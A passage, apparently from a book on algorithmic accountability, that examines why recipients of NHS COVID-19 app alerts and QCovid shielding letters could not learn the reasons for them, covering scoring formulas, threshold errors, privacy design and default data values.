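The Henan depositors could not check the city's explanations, partly because nobody had told them how the program chose a colour. British authorities published the calculations behind two of their pandemic warning systems, yet many people who received the warnings still could not find out why. The NHS COVID-19 app alerted users who had been near an infected person. QCovid, a statistical model, identified patients with a high risk of catching the virus and dying. Both calculations were public and could be understood, so other factors kept these people from learning the reasons for their warnings.

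### How the app scored an encounter

The app launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Phones that ran it exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and estimated the distance between them from the strength of the signal. If a user tested positive and agreed to share her codes, every other user's phone checked whether it had collected any of them. When a phone found a match, it calculated a score with the formula in NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020):

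Score = infectiousness factor × (time within 1 metre + sum of [time ÷ distance²] beyond 1 metre)

Beyond one metre, doubling the distance cut the score to a quarter. The infectiousness factor was highest for encounters on the day the infected person's symptoms began. The phone added up a day's encounters with that person, and if the total crossed a threshold, the app advised the user to isolate.

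The NHS did not state the unit of time, but it was almost certainly seconds. The app was meant to catch encounters of about 15 minutes within two metres. If the formula used minutes, a user would have needed eight hours at two metres to reach even 120, the lowest threshold the developers announced.

Suppose Leah spends 15 minutes two metres from a colleague whose infectiousness factor is 1. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, so she scores 900 ÷ 2² = 225. Whether she gets an alert depends on the threshold:

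| Encounter, with a factor of 1 | Score | Threshold of 900 | Threshold of 180 | Threshold of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes within 1 metre | 1,200 | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| 15 minutes at 2 metres | 225 | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| 10 minutes at 2 metres | 150 | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| 15 minutes at 3 metres | 100 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

### Five weeks at the wrong threshold

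The developers added the infectiousness factor when the app launched nationally. They meant to lower the threshold from 900 to 180 to allow for it, but did not. *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* (Briers, Charalambides and Holmes, 2020) describes an earlier version of the calculation, in which the factor was 1 at its peak and about 0.49 three days after symptoms began. The lower value would have reduced Leah's score from 225 to about 110.

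The developers disclosed the mistake on 29 October in the government blog post *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge global* (2020) and set the threshold at 120. HuffPost UK reported that thousands of people had not been told to isolate.

If Leah met her colleague in early October, she got no alert and had nothing to question. Knowing the formula would not have helped her, because the formula was correct and the mistake was in one setting, the threshold. An outsider could have found the mistake only by comparing the threshold in the running program with the one the developers intended.

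The October update also changed how phones estimated distance. Bluetooth signals bounce off walls and furniture, and the new version used the timing of successive signals to smooth out the echoes. Suppose the old version placed Leah's colleague three metres away and the new one correctly placed him at two. Her score would rise from 100 to 225 although she had sat in the same chair. We therefore cannot tell from the fall from 180 to 120 alone how much more readily the app sent alerts. The government expected more alerts in total but fewer to people at low risk.

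No formula could determine the right threshold. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, simulated 100,000 encounters and counted how many risky ones each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would flag. NHS Test and Trace's *The NHS COVID-19 app (Early October 2021 release)* (2021), an assessment of the app's effects on privacy, calls the final choice a judgement. It also reports three adjustments since the pilot, so 120 may not have been the last threshold. The app scored encounters the same way indoors and outdoors and ignored the user's age, although NHS Test and Trace accepted that both mattered.

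The method also changed. By April 2021, the app was scoring each stretch of up to 30 minutes separately and sending an alert only if a single stretch crossed the threshold (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023, *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*). On the paper's scale, 15 minutes at two metres from someone of standard infectiousness scores 1. The threshold was 1.11, so an encounter that official guidance classed as high risk could fall just short. If the infected person was in the most infectious period, which multiplied the score by 2.5, less than seven minutes at two metres was enough to trigger an alert.

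The method published in 2020 would have counted three separate ten-minute meetings at two metres together, but the later method would have scored each at 0.67 and triggered no alert. The NHS had promised to publish changes to the algorithm, but to check an alert, a user would have needed to know which version her phone was running.

### Why nobody could identify the encounter

Even with the right formula and threshold, Leah could not have checked her score without knowing which encounter had produced it. The designers built the app so that nobody could tell her. Ferretti and colleagues describe information about the infected person as "irretrievable by the app by design". Each phone broadcast a new code every 15 minutes and did the matching itself, and the central system kept no record of who had been near whom.

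The UK Health Security Agency's privacy notice for the NHS COVID-19 app warned users that the health department might be unable to answer requests for their data because it could not identify them. Users could look at the data on their own phones or call a health helpline. Helpline staff could discuss the advice but could not look up the encounter that triggered the warning.

Here the answer was unavailable because the government had chosen not to collect the information, not because officials withheld it or engineers failed to understand the program, as in earlier cases. Since the record did not exist, a court could not order the health department to release it, the way it could order Spain to release BOSCO's code.

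The earlier version that Briers and colleagues describe would have kept more data. When a user reported symptoms, the app would have uploaded her recent contacts to a central database, which would have calculated the scores. If she then tested negative, the system could have identified the people whose scores had depended on her and released them from the restrictions. Staff could also have used the records to help trace an alert to an encounter. But the records would have given the government a partial map of who met whom, which the later design avoided.

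The phone still had enough information to partly explain the alert, because it had calculated the date, length and approximate distance of each risky encounter. If Leah learned that the alert concerned 25 minutes on Tuesday evening, when she had been at home alone, she might suspect that her phone had detected a neighbour's phone through the wall. She would then have good reason to discount the advice.

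However, the date can identify the infected person if the user met only one friend that day, as Noa did. According to the privacy notice, a user who had been near only one other person could work out who was infected from any alert. Withholding the date therefore protects infected people whose contact met several people over the fortnight but only one on that day. There may be many such people, and they had agreed to share their codes on the understanding that they would stay anonymous. If more of them had refused, fewer people would have received a warning.

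The compromise of giving the date but not the hour would also suit most app users, with an approximate duration added. Israel's phone tracking allowed more precise answers because the security service knew whom it had matched, but the people it tracked had much less privacy.

### What the study of 7 million alerts found

The privacy design prevented explanations of single alerts but allowed researchers to test the system as a whole. After an alert, the phone sent the central server anonymous measurements of the encounter. If the user reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same measurements again, marked to show the result. Ferretti and colleagues used these records to study 7 million people whom the app notified between April 2021 and February 2022.

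The records had no personal identifier, so the researchers could not always tell whether two records came from the same person. They kept the cases in which only one person with a particular phone model, software version and area had received an alert on a given day. This left 60 per cent of the records.

The score was a good guide to relative risk. The estimated chance that an encounter led to a reported infection rose almost exactly in proportion to the score, by about 0.3 percentage points per unit. The length of exposure mattered most, and over the first few hours each extra hour added about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a reported infection. Half of all exposures lasted 40 minutes or less, but half of those that led to infection lasted six hours or more. People who seemed to live with the infected person made up only 6 per cent of contacts but 41 per cent of infections.

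A score that tracks risk well can still be poor at predicting what will happen to one person. About 240,000 of the 7 million people (roughly 3.4 per cent) reported a positive test, and some of them had caught the virus elsewhere. Someone whose only risky encounter barely crossed the threshold had about a 1 in 300 chance of a reported infection from it. Many infections went unreported, so the real risk was perhaps two or three times higher, but still small.

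The researchers also tested how well different measurements predicted who would later report a positive test. Using the length of exposure and the local infection rate, they could rank a random person who reported a positive test above a random person who did not 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. More complex machine-learning models hardly improved on this, so replacing the published formula with a less understandable one would have gained little.

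The study could not include encounters that fell below the threshold, and people who had received an alert may have been more likely to take a test. It also had no data on ventilation or immunity, so its risk estimates average over very different situations.

The app is easier to justify as a policy than by the odds for one user. Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that its contact tracing prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. A small risk spread over millions of people can justify asking all of them to be careful, because each infection may lead to many more.

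But in their study of 7 million alerts, Ferretti and colleagues found limited evidence for the rule's standard of 15 minutes at two metres, and calculated that tracing only exposures of more than an hour would have kept over 80 per cent of the effect. Someone whom the app advised to isolate after a 20-minute encounter could have used that figure to question the policy, but the study came out in December 2023, eight months after the app closed. The researchers think a similar analysis could be ready within weeks in a future epidemic.

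### How QCovid estimated risk

QCovid estimated how likely a person was to catch Covid-19 and die of it. Early in the pandemic, the NHS had advised people with certain serious conditions to "shield" by staying at home and avoiding contact with others as far as possible. England's Chief Medical Officer then commissioned QCovid to also identify people who were at high risk because of several less serious factors combined.

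In *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020) built the QCOVID model from the records of 6.08 million adults, 4,384 of whom died of Covid-19 between January and April 2020. The model estimates how much each factor raises or lowers a person's risk and combines these estimates into a single probability. The factors include age, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight for height), neighbourhood deprivation and a long list of illnesses and treatments.

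The researchers tested the formula on another 2.17 million people. The 5 per cent with the highest predicted risk accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths. The researchers warned that the absolute risks would change with the infection rate and social distancing.

NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* describes how the agency, which then ran the health service's national data systems, applied the model in February 2021. Senior doctors set two thresholds: a 0.5 per cent risk of catching the virus and dying, and a risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors.

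The relative threshold could put young people on the list even if they were very unlikely to die. Suppose a healthy 34-year-old woman had a 1 in 50,000 risk of dying. Another woman her age with ten times that risk would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, which is far below 0.5 per cent (1 in 200), but she would still be on the list. A letter that told her only that she was at "high risk" would not explain that her risk was high only compared with that of a healthy woman her age.

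### The letters of February 2021

Pulse, a magazine for family doctors (GPs), reported that NHS Digital had added 1.7 million people to the shielding list and that the NHS had asked GPs to give 820,000 of them priority for vaccination. The NHS sent the first of them a letter, *Important advice to keep you safe from coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2021). Under a heading about why the recipient had been identified, the letter said the likely reason was a "combination of underlying risk factors or health issues", but it did not name any. It also said that officials had been extra cautious and that the person's real risk might be lower.

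Many people asked their GP for an explanation. General Practice Content Commons' *Explainer information for patients about QCOVID* (2021) gave surgeries a ready-made reply saying that they could not repeat NHS Digital's analysis and were "unable to tell you why". Yet NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021) had told doctors that they could use a clinical version of QCovid to review these patients.

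Both statements can be true. A GP could enter a patient's details and get a new estimate, but NHS Digital had drawn its data from seven national datasets, which might not match the surgery's records. The clinical tool also gave only an overall risk. The Department of Health and Social Care and NHS Digital publish an example of its output, which states the patient's absolute and relative risk but not how much each factor contributed. A doctor with enough time could have produced a counterfactual explanation by changing one entry at a time to see what lowered the result, but in February 2021 most GPs were busy vaccinating people.

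The letters surprised many women who had had gestational diabetes, a form of high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and often disappears after the birth. These women made up about 20 per cent of the newly added patients at one Swindon practice. NHS Digital first told Pulse that the University of Oxford had confirmed the model was right to include them, since they are more likely to develop type 2 diabetes later. Within days, NHS Digital was reviewing the results. Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021) quotes NHS Digital's statement that some women's records may have wrongly identified them as having diabetes.

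The first answer defended the model, but the women needed to know what information the program had taken from their records. Suppose Hannah's blood sugar returned to normal after her daughter was born, but a national dataset still listed her as diabetic. Publishing QCovid's code could not reveal this error. If the letter had listed diabetes as one of the main reasons for her result, she could have spotted the mistake immediately.

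NHS Digital later accepted that women like Hannah did not need to be on the list. A woman could ask to come off it if she had no other significant condition, her BMI was between 16 and 41 and a recent blood test had not found diabetes. She would keep her priority for vaccination.

### Guesses in place of missing data

Other patients' records were missing a weight or ethnicity. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reports that NHS Digital had used default values for about 430,000 people. If a record had no BMI, the program used 31, which counts as obese. If it had no ethnicity, the program treated the patient as Black, the ethnicity with the highest risk. If it had no postcode, the program assumed average deprivation.

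Officials chose these default values because they thought it worse to overlook someone at high risk than to warn someone who was safe. That choice is defensible when the warning also comes with a vaccine. NHS Digital added that a single default was "highly unlikely" to put anyone over the threshold. But a default is a guess, and patients who did not know about it could not correct it.

Clift and colleagues estimated missing values from patterns in the rest of the data and measured the model's accuracy on that basis. Their results therefore do not establish how accurate the program that the NHS ran was for patients whose records contained defaults. An outsider would also have needed NHS Digital's separate list of defaults, in addition to the research paper and the code, to reproduce those patients' scores.

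NHS Digital marked each GP record to show whether the program had used a default. GPs could add people to the shielding list or remove them at any time, so a doctor who saw the mark could weigh the patient, run the clinical tool and correct the list. This was a better remedy than most people in earlier cases had, but it depended on the patient asking and the doctor having time. The National Audit Office found in *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown*, its report on the original shielding programme, that GPs varied in their willingness to add or remove people.

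The same report suggests that simpler criteria alone would not have solved the problem. The original list was based mainly on particular diagnoses and used no risk score, but people still struggled to understand why they had received a letter. In May 2020, officials added 235,000 people without telling their GPs at the same time.

### What would have been a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason in these cases would have been short, and it would have depended on what the person could check or decide:

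| Person | What she needed to know | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| App user matched through a wall | The date, length and estimated distance of the encounter | Her phone |
| App user who had a real but brief encounter | How often such encounters lead to infection | Researchers, once they had studied the results |
| Woman with past gestational diabetes | That the program had treated her as diabetic | NHS Digital |
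| Patient with no recorded weight | That the program had assumed a BMI of 31 | NHS Digital, with a mark in her GP record |

Recipients did not need the full formula. QCovid's letters could have listed the two or three factors that most raised the person's risk and any value that NHS Digital had assumed. Privacy was less of an obstacle here than in the app, because the information concerned only the recipient. A letter that mentioned HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis could still have revealed it to someone else who opened the letter, so the NHS might have had to give such details through a secure website or a doctor.

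A computer had already assembled every factor to calculate the scores. Producing 1.7 million personal letters would still have taken extra work, and officials wanted to vaccinate people quickly, but the NHS could have sent the general letter first and made the factors available a week or two later, without delaying vaccination.

### Whether advice needs less explanation than an order

The letters and alerts were advice. In *QCovid® case study*, Jo Mulligan of the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, applied lessons from a failed attempt to award school grades by algorithm in 2020. One lesson was that people must know how to appeal. She found this lesson less relevant to QCovid because patients could ignore the advice and could leave the list, on their own or through their GP.

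A good argument for this view is that an order claims to create a duty, and the authority may punish people who disobey, whereas someone who receives mistaken advice can disregard it without having to persuade anybody that it is wrong. In England, a person whom a human contact tracer told to isolate had a legal duty to do so from 28 September 2020 and could be fined for going out. The law made an exception for app alerts.

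The app's anonymity also made enforcement almost impossible, since officials who did not know who had received an alert could hardly fine anyone for ignoring it. The same lack of records that prevented an explanation therefore also limited the government's power. The design is much easier to defend for a warning than it would have been for an order, because a binding alert would have forced a wrongly matched user to stay at home over an encounter that no tribunal could investigate.

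The line between advice and legal duty was not always clear. In Wales, anyone who applied for a payment to help them isolate became legally required to isolate, even if the application failed. An app user who needed the money therefore had to accept a legal duty based on an encounter that nobody could identify. The health department did not think that the app made automated decisions as defined by the GDPR, but it chose to provide the safeguards for such decisions anyway.

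Advice can also change people's lives almost as much as an order does. In May 2020, 94 per cent of people on the original shielding list said they were following the guidance completely or mostly. The letters of February 2021 advised recipients not to go to work, even if they could not work from home. On Lazar's account, power includes the ability to shape people's options and beliefs, so a health service that persuades a million people to stay at home exercises a good deal of power without threatening anyone.

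People who receive an order need reasons mainly so that they can comply or appeal, while people who receive advice need them to decide how much weight to give it. The NHS told patients that it was writing so that they could make "an informed choice". Hannah had to weigh the danger of the virus against weeks without seeing her family or colleagues, and she could not do so sensibly without knowing whether her result reflected a real illness or an old entry in a database. Advice may need less justification than an order because it takes away less freedom, but it can need just as much explanation.

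Besides advising people to shield, the list moved those under 65 ahead of others in their vaccination group while vaccines were scarce, so other patients had to wait longer. Choosing not to shield did not change anyone's place in the queue. GPs could see which of their patients NHS Digital had assessed and left off the list, but those patients received no letter. A man whose risk fell just below the threshold because his records omitted a diagnosis would have had good reason to object if he had known that a program had assessed him.
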